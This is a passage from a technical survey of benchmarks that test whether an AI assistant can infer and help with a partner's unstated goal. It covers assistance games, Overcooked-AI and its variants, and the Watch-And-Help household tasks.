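# Benchmarks that test whether an AI can help a partner whose goal it has not been told

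## How a test of help with an unstated goal is built

In a hidden-goal assistance benchmark, an AI system (the *assistant*) works beside a person, or a program standing in for one (the *partner*), without being told the partner's goal. The partner and whoever scores the test know the goal, but the assistant has to work it out, mostly by watching, while the job is already under way. Researchers have built such tests in simulated apartments (Watch-And-Help and Online Watch-And-Help) and in Minecraft (the Minecraft Building Assistance Game). The cooking game Overcooked-AI poses a related problem, in which both players know the goal but the assistant does not know how its partner will pursue it.

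A woman laying a table sets down one plate and one fork and says nothing. An assistant standing next to the cutlery drawer could fetch a second fork, which would save her a walk if she expects a guest but would have to be put back if she is eating alone. Because she has given no instruction, the assistant has to estimate what she wants and decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on, and sometimes the right decision is to do nothing.

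*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Online Watch-And-Help, a test whose tasks include laying a table for one, two or three people. In one example, the assistant picks up a fork, infers that the partner needs no more forks, and puts it back.

### The assistance game

The usual formal description is the *assistance game*, in which two players earn the same reward, and so have no conflict of interest, but only one of them knows what the reward depends on.

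Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game from these ingredients (H stands for the human, R for the robot):

- S, the set of states the world can be in, for example where the plates, the forks and the two players are.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the partner and to the assistant.
- Θ, the set of possible *reward parameters*. One member of the set, θ, fixes the goal.
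- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive when they take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s and the goal is θ.
- p(s₁, θ), the probability distribution that yields a starting state and a goal.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the next state is s′.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

θ can be anything that specifies the task, such as the number of places to set at a table, the blueprint of a house or, for a coding assistant, the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

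A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action. The partner's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), takes in the state and θ. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), takes in the history h, which is all states and both players' actions so far. It does not take in θ. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, explain that the assistant needs the whole history and not just the current state because any earlier action may carry evidence about the goal. For example, a partner who opens the glass cabinet and closes it again leaves the room unchanged but reveals something about her goal.

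Together the two policies produce a joint expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

J is the total reward of an episode, averaged over chance and over the possible goals, with later rewards counting for less when γ is below 1. For a given partner policy, an assistant policy that maximizes J is a *best response*. Because J averages over goals, a best response may trade off help with one goal against help with another, so it need not be the best way to help with any single goal.

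### One decision-maker and one hidden fact

Fixing the partner's policy leaves the assistant as the only player in the game. The partner still acts, but the assistant can treat her actions as chance events with definite probabilities. The game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts step by step without seeing the whole state. The whole state here is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but never θ, which stays the same throughout the episode.

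Fern and colleagues picture a set of ordinary decision problems, one for each possible goal, that all share the same rooms and objects. At the start of an episode, the assistant is placed in one of these problems at random without being told which. An assistant that knew which problem it was in could simply solve it; the literature calls this an *oracle assistant*.

Everything the assistant has learned about the goal fits into a belief b(θ), a probability for each θ. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each action of the partner:

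bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ bₜ(θ) × πᴴ(aₜᴴ | sₜ, θ)

The likelihood comes entirely from the partner's policy. The assistant chose its own action without knowing θ, so that action gives no evidence about θ. Once the assistant has seen both actions, the next state adds no evidence, because the transition function T does not depend on θ. Fern and colleagues allow T to vary with the goal, so in their version changes of state are evidence too.

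*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which works through a block-building task with a hidden target shape, uses the same kind of belief and makes explicit that its update depends on the partner's whole policy, πᴴ, and not only on the action she took. An action is evidence for one goal only to the extent that she would have been less likely to take it under the others. This matters a great deal for experiments with simulated people, because an assistant with a wrong model of πᴴ will misread the evidence, however well it plans.

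Laidlaw and colleagues credit the equivalence between finding a best response and solving a POMDP to Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a contribution to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The equivalence lets researchers use general POMDP methods, but solving the problem can still take a lot of computation. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the world contains no randomness. No efficient general algorithm is known for problems in this class. Their proof relies on a partner whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the episode is over. They also show that a short-sighted assistant does nearly as well as the oracle in an easier class of problems, where the partner is competent alone, takes up useful help and loses nothing from useless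 help. The assistant's shortfall is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which for equally likely goals grows only with the logarithm of their number.

### The fork in numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the table is equally likely to be for one or for two. The partner has put down one plate. If the table is for two, she goes back for a second plate with probability 0.8 (otherwise she does something else first). If it is for one, she goes back with probability 0.05, perhaps because the first plate is chipped. Fetching a second fork saves 6 steps if she needs it and adds 8 steps if she does not, because somebody has to return it and it gets in the way until then.

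Before she moves, fetching the fork has an expected gain of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1 step. Then she goes back for a second plate. The probability that the table is for two becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.4 / 0.425 ≈ 0.94

and the expected gain rises to 0.94 × 6 − 0.06 × 8, or about +5.2 steps.

| What the assistant has seen | Probability of a table for two | Expected gain from fetching the fork |
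|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| The partner goes back for a second plate | 0.94 | +5.2 |
| The partner does something else | 0.17 | −5.6 |

So the assistant should wait, and fetch the fork only if she goes for the plate. Judged from the start, that plan is worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.025 × 8 = 2.2 steps on average. The oracle assistant, which fetches the fork exactly when the table is for two, would gain 3. Guessing at once loses 1, and never helping gains nothing. (All this supposes that the fork is as useful after the wait as before it. A delay that ate up more than 5.5 of the 6 steps would make waiting pointless.)

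Suppose real people go back for a second plate 70% of the time when they are eating alone, perhaps because they want somewhere to put the bread. Seeing someone go back for a second plate then leaves the probability of a table for two at only 0.53, and fetching the fork loses half a step on average. An assistant that still assumes a probability of 0.05 for people eating alone will be 94% sure the table is for two and will fetch the fork. It would nevertheless look excellent in a test with a simulated partner that behaves as the assistant assumes.

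### Where the model comes from, and partners who teach

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already modelled assistance as a POMDP with a hidden goal in a 2007 conference paper with the same title as their 2014 article. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named this model the *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. The 2014 article reports trials in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a desktop task, where the user clicks through directories to reach a folder and the assistant offers shortcuts.

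Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) arrived at a more general structure in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their worry was different: a capable machine might pursue an objective its users had misstated. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from behaviour assumed to be optimal or nearly so. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model treats the human as part of the environment and takes her behaviour as given. The main change in the 2016 paper is to make her a player, who may accept a worse result now to show the robot what she wants.

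An example about office supplies shows why a human might give up a little value to show a robot what she wants. She makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and only she knows θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she likes paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that takes this to mean she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

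Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best *pair* of policies is also a POMDP, though it is much larger than the assistant's problem with a fixed partner. The decision-maker in this POMDP is an imaginary coordinator who, at every step, gives the human a rule specifying an action for each possible θ. With five actions and twenty goals, there are 5²⁰ such rules, about 95 trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. This made larger problems solvable, and in their solutions the human teaches and the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching.

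A benchmark with a ready-made simulated partner tests the simpler problem of finding the best response to a fixed partner policy, πᴴ. The partner sees the state, so it can correct mistakes, for example by undoing a misplaced block. But if its policy depends only on the state and the goal, it cannot notice that the assistant is slow to infer the goal and make its next move more obvious. People can do this, which is one reason scores with simulated partners might understate how well an assistant works with a person. There are also more familiar reasons they might overstate it.

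### What the builder of a benchmark has to supply

The goals have to vary, or an assistant could learn the one answer in training. They should also have some structure, so that an assistant can infer something about the rest of the work from seeing part of it. Online Watch-And-Help generates goals from templates. Its table-laying template requires equal numbers of plates, forks and one kind of glass on one of two tables, for one to three people, which makes 12 goals. The Minecraft game takes its goals from a dataset of houses and reserves some of the houses for testing. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that the game has around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

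In both cases the assistant trains on examples from the same kind of source that supplies the test. An assistant in a stranger's kitchen would have no such examples. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) argue that inferring a partner's goal becomes hard when there are many possible goals or when the possibilities are hard to list. They propose an assistant that skips the inference and increases the partner's *empowerment*, her ability to control her surroundings, whatever her goal is.

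For the partner, a benchmark can recruit people, but people are slow and expensive, and training may take a very large number of episodes. Most of the work therefore falls to *simulated partners*. The simplest sort contains a planner that receives the goal, finds a good way to reach it and follows it, perhaps with some noise. A common noise model chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that good actions are frequent and bad ones occasional. Other simulated partners come out of learning:

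- *Self-play* trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, which can leave it with habits that only its copies share.
- *Behaviour cloning* trains a model on recordings of people, by supervised learning, to predict what they would do next.
- *piKL* combines cloning with planning. It searches for rewarding actions but stays close to a model cloned from human data.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that earlier work on assistance games used partners based on planning or reinforcement learning, which can differ a good deal from real people.

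The builder must also decide what evidence the assistant gets. In Watch-And-Help, it sees a recorded demonstration of the task beforehand. In the online version, it sees only the state of the apartment and the partner's actions as they happen, and it is not told which of the five types of household task the partner is doing. Many assistants infer the goal by *inverse planning*. They work out what a partner with each candidate goal would plan to do, and favour the goals under which the observed actions were likely. The assistant that Puig and colleagues built does a rough version of this. A neural network proposes 20 goals, a planner predicts the partner's next steps under each, and the assistant drops a goal when the partner does something outside the predicted plan. For example, when the partner walks to the dishwasher, the assistant drops goals involving apples and salmon that are elsewhere.

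The test must penalize wrong help, or the best policy would be to try everything. In the Minecraft game, a correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, because the reward is the reduction in the number of actions still needed to turn the current structure into the goal. An assistant must also be free to do nothing, so Fern and colleagues include a "noop" action. Online Watch-And-Help penalizes errors less directly, through the time they waste, so some errors barely affect the result. When Puig and colleagues stopped their assistant from returning objects that the partner turned out not to need, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment but was only marginally slower.

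Finally, a test needs baselines to compare scores against. The partner's score when working alone shows whether the assistant helps at all. An assistant that pursues a randomly chosen goal shows how much comes from simply having a second agent, and the difference between its score and that of an assistant that watches the partner can be attributed to inference. Puig and colleagues add an assistant modelled on *AvE*, which pursues whatever subgoal is most common across randomly sampled goals. It helped little in their apartments. Such general-purpose help may be more useful elsewhere. In Minecraft, for example, an assistant that sees its partner mark out the foundation of a house can dig it without knowing much about the roof.

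The oracle assistant, which knows the goal, sets the top of the scale. Its score shows how well one particular planner does with that knowledge, so a better planner could beat it, although people often treat the score as a ceiling. The gap between the oracle's score and that of the assistant under test estimates how much not knowing the goal lowers the score, if the two are about equally good at everything else.

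### What the scores measure

*Speedup* compares how long the task takes with and without the assistant. Puig and colleagues define it as L_M / L_H − 1, where L_M is the number of steps the partner needs alone and L_H is the number the two need together. If help cuts the task from 60 steps to 40, the speedup is 0.5. A score of 0 means the assistant didn't help, and a negative score means it slowed the partner down. Two equally able workers who split a job perfectly would score 1, though a pair can score higher if the assistant starts nearer to the things the task requires. The oracle in Online Watch-And-Help, which knew the full goal, scored 1.29, so the task took a little under half as long as it took the partner alone.

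In building tasks, effort is often more interesting than time, and Laidlaw and colleagues count *partner actions*, the blocks that the human places or breaks. This number is only meaningful next to the percentage of the goal that the pair completed, because a partner who gives up halfway through a house also takes fewer actions. In a good result, the partner takes fewer actions than she needs alone, and the pair completes at least as much of the house.

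Another reported measure is the *share of the goal built by the assistant*. An idle assistant may do no harm and leave the completion rate unchanged, but its share will be zero. A high share can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how much effort the partner spent supervising the assistant, so it should be read together with the number of actions the partner took.

To measure the *accuracy of the inferred goal*, Puig and colleagues compare the assistant's internal estimate of the goal with the true one. They express each goal as a list of conditions (this many forks on that table) and score the match by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the inferred items that belong to the true goal, and recall is the fraction of the true goal's items that the assistant inferred. For example, if each object counts as one item, an assistant that infers two plates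 and two forks when the partner wants one of each has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67.

An assistant can infer the goal accurately without helping. If it identifies the goal only when the partner finishes, its final F1 is perfect but it has been no use. Puig and colleagues therefore plot F1 over the course of the task, where an early rise matters more than a high final score. An assistant can also help without knowing the full goal. In Online Watch-And-Help, an assistant that knows the partner needs plates, but not on which table, can hand them to her and let her put them down. Some assistants never explicitly estimate the goal, so only the measures of help apply to them.

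Theorists also measure *regret*, the gap between what the pair earned and what it could have earned. Fern and colleagues measure it against the oracle assistant, holding the partner's behaviour fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 conference paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies interactions that repeat many times. It defines *assistance regret* against the best pair of policies in hindsight, so the loss grows if the partner signals badly or the assistant misreads her.

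## Overcooked-AI: a known goal and an unknown partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built Overcooked-AI from the video game *Overcooked*, in which players run a restaurant kitchen together. Two cooks share a small grid. At each time step, each cook moves one square, stands still or "interacts" with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and let them cook for 20 time steps. One cook then fetches a dish, fills it with soup and takes it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. Episodes in the 2019 experiments last 400 steps, and a score of 200 means the pair served ten soups in that time.

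The five original kitchens, or *layouts*, make different demands:

- In *Cramped Room*, the cooks share a small space and easily bump into each other.
- In *Asymmetric Advantages*, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup, so each should do what their side of the kitchen makes easy.
- In *Coordination Ring*, the cooks travel round a loop between two corners and block each other if they choose opposite directions.
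- In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- In *Counter Circuit*, the best plan is to pass onions across a counter, which is less obvious than carrying them round it.

Carroll and colleagues wanted a cooperative game because a partner's mistakes hurt both players, whereas an opponent's mistakes in a competitive game only help. Since both players earn the same reward, an assistant that counts on a flawless partner loses when the partner makes a mistake. In the paper's smallest example, the assistant aims for a joint payoff of 8 but gets 1 because the partner takes the wrong branch.

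### Training with and without a model of people

The 2019 experiments tested whether an assistant trained only with other programs can cook with a partner who plays like a person. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen, and split the games into two halves. They trained a separate simulated partner on each half to imitate the players. Assistants could train with the first partner, but the researchers reserved the second, the *human proxy*, for the test.

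Some assistants trained without human data, either by self-play or in a population of three agents, where altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. Another learned by trial and error while playing with the first cloned partner. For comparison, Carroll and colleagues also used that cloned partner as an assistant and trained a "gold standard" assistant with the human proxy.

The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match the cloned model, which only imitates human play. The assistant that had trained with the first cloned partner beat them both and came closer to the gold standard. After watching the games, the researchers suspected that this assistant was more adaptable. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they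 would wait for the partner to deliver a soup from it while the partner was filling the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues present these scores as bar charts. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives exact figures for three of the kitchens and uses the human models from 2019 to test newer assistants. One of the newer methods, *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), uses no human data. It builds a pool of self-play agents, including half-trained versions that stand in for less skilled players, and then trains one assistant to work with the whole pool. The two numbers in each cell are for the assistant's two possible starting positions.

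| Layout | Best earlier score with the human models | FCP, as retrained by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 141.1 / 84.6 | 282.8 / 203.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 92.7 / 107.3 | 161.3 / 161.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 54.5 / 55.8 | 95.9 / 92.7 |

Assistants that had never trained on human play beat the previous best results by 50% or more. Yu and colleagues trained each policy for 100 million steps, while the 2019 population agents trained for only 5 to 11 million, so part of the original gap may have come from shorter training. The table doesn't include an assistant that trained with a cloned human for equally long, so it doesn't show how much human data helps.

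The 2019 planning experiment is harder to interpret. Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner that computes the best joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step, then replans based on what the partner did. Paired with a copy of itself, the planner outscored the agents trained by self-play. Its score fell sharply when it was paired with the human proxy, largely because it was designed for a partner that moves optimally and the proxy was much slower.

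They then gave a planner a model of its partner. The score recovered when the model was the human proxy's exact policy. When it was the other cloned model, trained on the other half of the same recordings, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the episode and earned little or nothing. A slightly wrong πᴴ made the assistant hardly usable, an extreme case of the misreading in the fork example.

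But the experiment covered only two kitchens, and to keep the computation manageable, both the planner and the simulated partners always took their most likely action. Two deterministic players who misjudge each other can repeat the same useless exchange forever. A little randomness would presumably have broken some of these loops. The assistant that learned by trial and error benefited considerably from the same imperfect model. The result is therefore stronger evidence that exact planning is brittle than that approximate models of people have little value.

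### Why the standard game does not test goal inference

Both cooks know the recipe and what a soup is worth. In the notation of the assistance game, Θ has a single member, so the belief b(θ) is certain from the start and never changes. The assistant doesn't know the partner's policy, πᴴ, which determines which pot she will use, which way she will walk around the ring, and how much time she will waste.

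One could treat the partner's style of play as the hidden parameter in a POMDP much like the one for a hidden goal, but the reward would not depend on it. A third onion in the pot is progress whatever the partner's style, so an assistant can earn a lot of reward by doing generally useful things and keeping out of the way. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) warn in *NestRL* that training with a wide range of partners can produce this kind of assistant, which plays adequately with every partner without identifying which one it has.

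Carroll and colleagues considered whether their assistant did better simply because its training partner, a model cloned from human play, was more erratic than a self-play agent and so taught it to cope with more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should have had a similar benefit but did not help much.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, directly examined the role of unfamiliar situations. For each kitchen, they trained ten agents by self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself, and then paired every agent with every other, a test called *cross-play*. A second group of ten also trained by self-play, but started their practice episodes from situations collected from mixed pairs, so they experienced situations that arise with unfamiliar partners without training with one.

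| Layout | With its own copy | With the other agents | With the other agents, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with unknown partners come mostly from situations missing in training, and that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. They also claim that training from varied starts nearly closes the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers in every kitchen, but their results support this less well than the claim about missing situations. The gap nearly closes in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, agents trained from varied starts scored 269 with their own copies and 71 points less with strangers,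 compared with a loss of 118 without varied starts. In Counter Circuit, the loss fell from 104 to 44.

These unfamiliar partners were also all trained with the same method, so they are a narrow sample. The cross-play scores for Cramped Room show no problem, but Gessler and colleagues saw agents from the 2019 paper stall in that layout when a human player left plates on several counters.

### Inferring the partner's next subtask

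Even when an assistant knows the recipe, it can benefit from working out what its partner is about to do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Too many cooks*, using their own Overcooked-style kitchens, where cooks chop tomatoes and lettuce, combine them on a plate and deliver the dish. Each recipe consists of subtasks, such as "bring the lettuce to the knife". The cooks cannot talk. Each one keeps a probability for every possible *allocation* of cooks to subtasks. With two subtasks and two cooks, there are four allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same subtask.

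The method, *Bayesian Delegation*, is a form of inverse planning. Writing ta for an allocation, it updates the probabilities by

P(ta | history) ∝ P(ta) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, ta)

where aₜ stands for the actions of all the cooks at step t, and

P(aₜ | sₜ, ta) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp(β Q(sₜ, aₜⁱ; τᵢ))

Here τᵢ is the subtask the allocation gives to cook i, and Q measures how far an action advances that subtask. β sets how efficient the cooks are assumed to be. At 0 they act at random, and at very high values they never waste a step. The starting probabilities P(ta) are higher for allocations that would take less time, and they exclude subtasks that nobody can begin yet. Each cook then assumes the most probable allocation is true and plans its own part.

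Suppose a cook carries a chopped tomato towards a counter. She may be about to put it on a plate, or she may be setting it aside so she can chop the lettuce. A few steps later, one of these explanations fits her path much better than the other.

In nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, two cooks using Bayesian Delegation finished in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 71.1 for cooks who ignored each other and always took the quickest subtask. The pair needed 50.4 steps without the method's sensible starting probabilities, and 37.6 with them but without updating from what the other cook did. Watching the partner therefore saved about 6%, and most of the benefit came from knowing which jobs were worth doing next. Watching helped more with three cooks (34.5 steps with updating, 41.3 without) and in a divided kitchen where a salad could be put together in three different orders. There, cooks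 that didn't update could end up facing each other, each holding an item that had to be combined with the other's, and neither putting theirs down.

The calculation is the same as in the previous section, with an allocation in place of θ, but the problem is easier. The recipe and the state of the kitchen give the assistant a short list of subtasks. It sees evidence about which one is right within seconds, and a wrong guess usually wastes a few steps, whereas a wrong guess about the goal can produce the wrong dish.

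### Partners with private tastes

Yu and colleagues added a kitchen in which that can happen. In *Distant Tomato*, the cooks can make a soup from three onions or from three tomatoes. Both soups earn points, but the tomatoes are further away, so making onion soup earns points faster. Every agent in the FCP training pool learned to make only onion soup, so the resulting assistant had never trained with a partner who wanted tomatoes. When a partner started a tomato soup, the assistant put onions in the pot, and the mixed soup earned no points.

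Variety in the pool had not prevented this, because all its members wanted the same thing and differed only in skill and habits. Yu and colleagues' remedy, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives the practice partners different things to want:

1. List the events that a cook might care about, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draw a random weight for each. The weighted sum of events is a private reward.
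2. For each private reward, train two agents together. One maximizes the private reward and the other maximizes the points of the game.
3. Keep a set of the private-reward agents whose event counts differ widely from each other, and discard near-duplicates.
4. Fill the other half of the pool, which has 36 members in all, with varied agents that want only points.
5. Train the assistant with partners drawn at random from the pool, without telling it which one it has.

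Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is an equilibrium strategy under some private reward. Private rewards can therefore represent every partner who doesn't adapt to the assistant. The version they can compute covers only preferences that someone can express as weights on a list of events.

They tested hidden-utility self-play on scripted partners that were not in the training pool. In Distant Tomato, with a partner that only put tomatoes in pots, it averaged 277.9 points, while FCP averaged 15.6 and two other methods that rely on varied but point-seeking partners averaged 20.1 and 23.3. The gap was smaller when the scripted partner also spent half its time trying to deliver soup, with hidden-utility self-play scoring 234.6 and FCP 177.9. In the onion-only kitchens with the cloned human models, where partners' preferences matter little, hidden-utility self-play was ahead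 of FCP in Asymmetric Advantages (300.3 against 282.8 from the first position) and level with it in Coordination Ring.

These results show that an assistant can learn to go along with a preference it has not been told about. The setup is still not an assistance game, because the assistant is rewarded with the game's points and not the partner's private reward. It has a reason to help with tomato soup only because tomato soup also scores. Another scripted partner spends the whole episode putting dishes on the counters, and the test measures how many soups the pair serves despite this (78.5 points in Counter Circuit, against 57.0 for FCP). If the partner's goal really were to fill the counters with dishes, the right help would be to bring more dishes, which would lower the score.

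### Recipes that only one cook can see

*OvercookedV2*, a new environment built by Gessler and colleagues, hides part of the goal. At the start of each episode, the program picks a three-ingredient recipe at random from a set of possible recipes. A block in the kitchen displays the recipe, but a cook can see the block only from within a fixed distance, so the floor plan determines whether one cook or both can read it. The researchers designed three families of kitchens in which one cook knows the recipe and the other has to find it out.

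In the first, *Grounded Coordination*, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other, but pressing it loses points. *Test-Time Protocol Formation* has no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code during play. *Demo Cook* has neither the button nor this feedback, so the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot. This family comes closest to the hidden-goal problem, with the set of recipes as Θ.

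Agents that trained by self-play in the simpler Demo Cook kitchen scored 172 with their own copies and 36 in cross-play. In the simpler of the kitchens where cooks have to form a code, the cross-play score was −81, because wrong deliveries lose points. Recordings of the games show that agents scored so highly with their copies because they had invented private signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that a stranger could not understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person may want to teach a robot, but two programs that learn together can agree on a way of teaching that no person would recognize. When that happens, a high joint score is no evidence that the assistant can read ordinary behaviour.

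Gessler and colleagues argue that wider experience alone can't solve the new kitchens, and their figures support this for most of them. In the larger Demo Cook kitchen, varied starting situations barely changed the gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and with strangers (cross-play), which was 138 points with varied starts and 140 without. In the smaller Demo Cook kitchen, however, varied starts raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 and cut the gap from 138 to 54, about the same proportion as in the old Counter Circuit. So at least one kitchen with a hidden recipe may mostly test whether agents have seen enough odd situations. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still uses this smaller kitchen to test whether agents can communicate implicitly through what they carry and cook.

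Other researchers have hidden different things. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) hides what the partner can do, so the assistant may be paired with a cook who can't pick up vegetables. Biswas and colleagues offer three salads, each needing one ingredient from each side of the kitchen. The assistant has to work out which salad its partner is making, but she may be about to switch to the one she thinks the assistant is making. The pair's main problem is agreeing on a salad, so the training method uses practice partners that adapt.

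In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) limit each cook's view to a small window, so the assistant can lose sight of its partner. The assistant continually estimates where the partner is and what she will do next. In an open burrito kitchen, adding these estimates raised the average score with unfamiliar simulated partners from 182 to 249. When the researchers switched off only the estimates in a finished assistant, the score fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight, which is direct evidence that the assistant was using the estimates.

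### Language models in the kitchen

Most of the newer Overcooked-style kitchens built for large language models state the recipe or the orders. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test for models that process images as well as text, gives the recipe for three-onion soup in its rules. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), the instructions for one of the language-model planners ask it to infer a silent teammate's intent from her position and what she is holding, but they also list the active orders, so the planner is again inferring a subtask. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives both agents the full recipe and prevents them from sending messages. Almost every method then delivers the dish in almost every episode, so the paper compares methods by the number of dishes they deliver per episode.

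*DuoCook* (2026) is a harder kitchen benchmark for language models. Five models completed between 7.5% and 35% of the orders across 20 maps. But a single model controls both cooks, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can understand a partner.

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an unstated goal. Only one of its two agents knows how to complete the task, and each can reach only part of the equipment. The informed agent tells the other what to do in plain language, so the benchmark tests how well they ask, explain and respond. With GPT-4o playing both parts, the pair succeeded in 94% of attempts at the easiest of six levels and 4% at the hardest. These results come from models from early 2025 and before, so they are weak evidence about current ones. None of these five tests includes an agent that has to learn an unstated order purely by watching.

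The original five kitchens are still a standard test, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports scores with human proxies in each of them. A high score is good evidence that an assistant can share a workspace with partners like those in the test, stay out of their way and do the jobs they leave, but poor evidence that it can help a partner whose goal is unstated. In Yu and colleagues' results, FCP tied with the best of their methods at 161 points in Coordination Ring, where everybody wants onion soup. In Distant Tomato, the assistant trained with FCP put onions in the tomato soup.

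## Household tasks: Watch-And-Help and its online version

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) splits each task into two stages. The assistant isn't told the goal. In the *watch* stage, it sees one recording of its partner doing a household job alone, from start to finish. In the *help* stage, the two are in a different apartment, and the assistant has to help her do the same job in as few steps as possible. To do this, it has to work out what she was trying to achieve. Replaying her recorded actions would be useless, because plates that were in the dishwasher in one apartment may be in a cupboard in the other.

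### The apartments, the goals and the partner

The tasks take place in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator with seven furnished apartments where two characters can act at the same time. A character can walk (one metre per step), open and close things, pick things up and put them down. On average, it has 167 actions to choose from at each step. The assistants in the paper receive a *scene graph* instead of pictures. This is a list of objects and the relations between them, such as a plate on a table. During the help stage, the graph leaves out rooms the assistant isn't in and the insides of closed cupboards.

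A goal is a list of *predicates*, each with a count. For example, "ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1" asks for any two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. There are 30 predicates, grouped into five activities (laying the table, putting away groceries, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading a book with a snack), and each goal contains between two and eight predicates. Scoring is easy because a program can check whether every predicate holds. Goals in this format can't include preferences about how the task is done, such as keeping the counters clear while cooking.

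The simulated partner knows the goal but not where everything is. For each object out of sight, the program keeps a probability for every place the object could be, and it updates these probabilities when the partner opens a cupboard. At each step, it samples one arrangement of the apartment that fits what the partner has seen, searches for a good order in which to satisfy the predicates, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. Then it plans again, so if the assistant has meanwhile put a plate on the table, the partner can move on to something else.

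An episode succeeds if every predicate holds within 250 steps and fails otherwise. Puig and colleagues, who presented the challenge at the 2021 ICLR machine-learning conference, provide 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. The test goals do not appear in training, and the help stage of each test task takes place in one of two apartments reserved for testing.

### Reading a goal from a finished job

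For the watch stage, Puig and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the count of each predicate from the recording. On the ordinary test set, it reached a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.96, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for guessing. A version given only the last moment of the recording scored 0.79 and 0.75. When the network received a list of the partner's actions instead of the changing scene, both figures rose to 0.99.

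Inferring the goal is fairly easy when the assistant can watch the whole task. If a partner has twice picked up a plate and put it on the table, her goal is mostly clear, and the final state of the room shows the result. Inference was harder when Puig and colleagues combined two activities in one goal, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Precision fell to 0.68 and recall to 0.64 because the network had overfitted to the combinations it saw in training.

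### Capable helpers with the wrong goal

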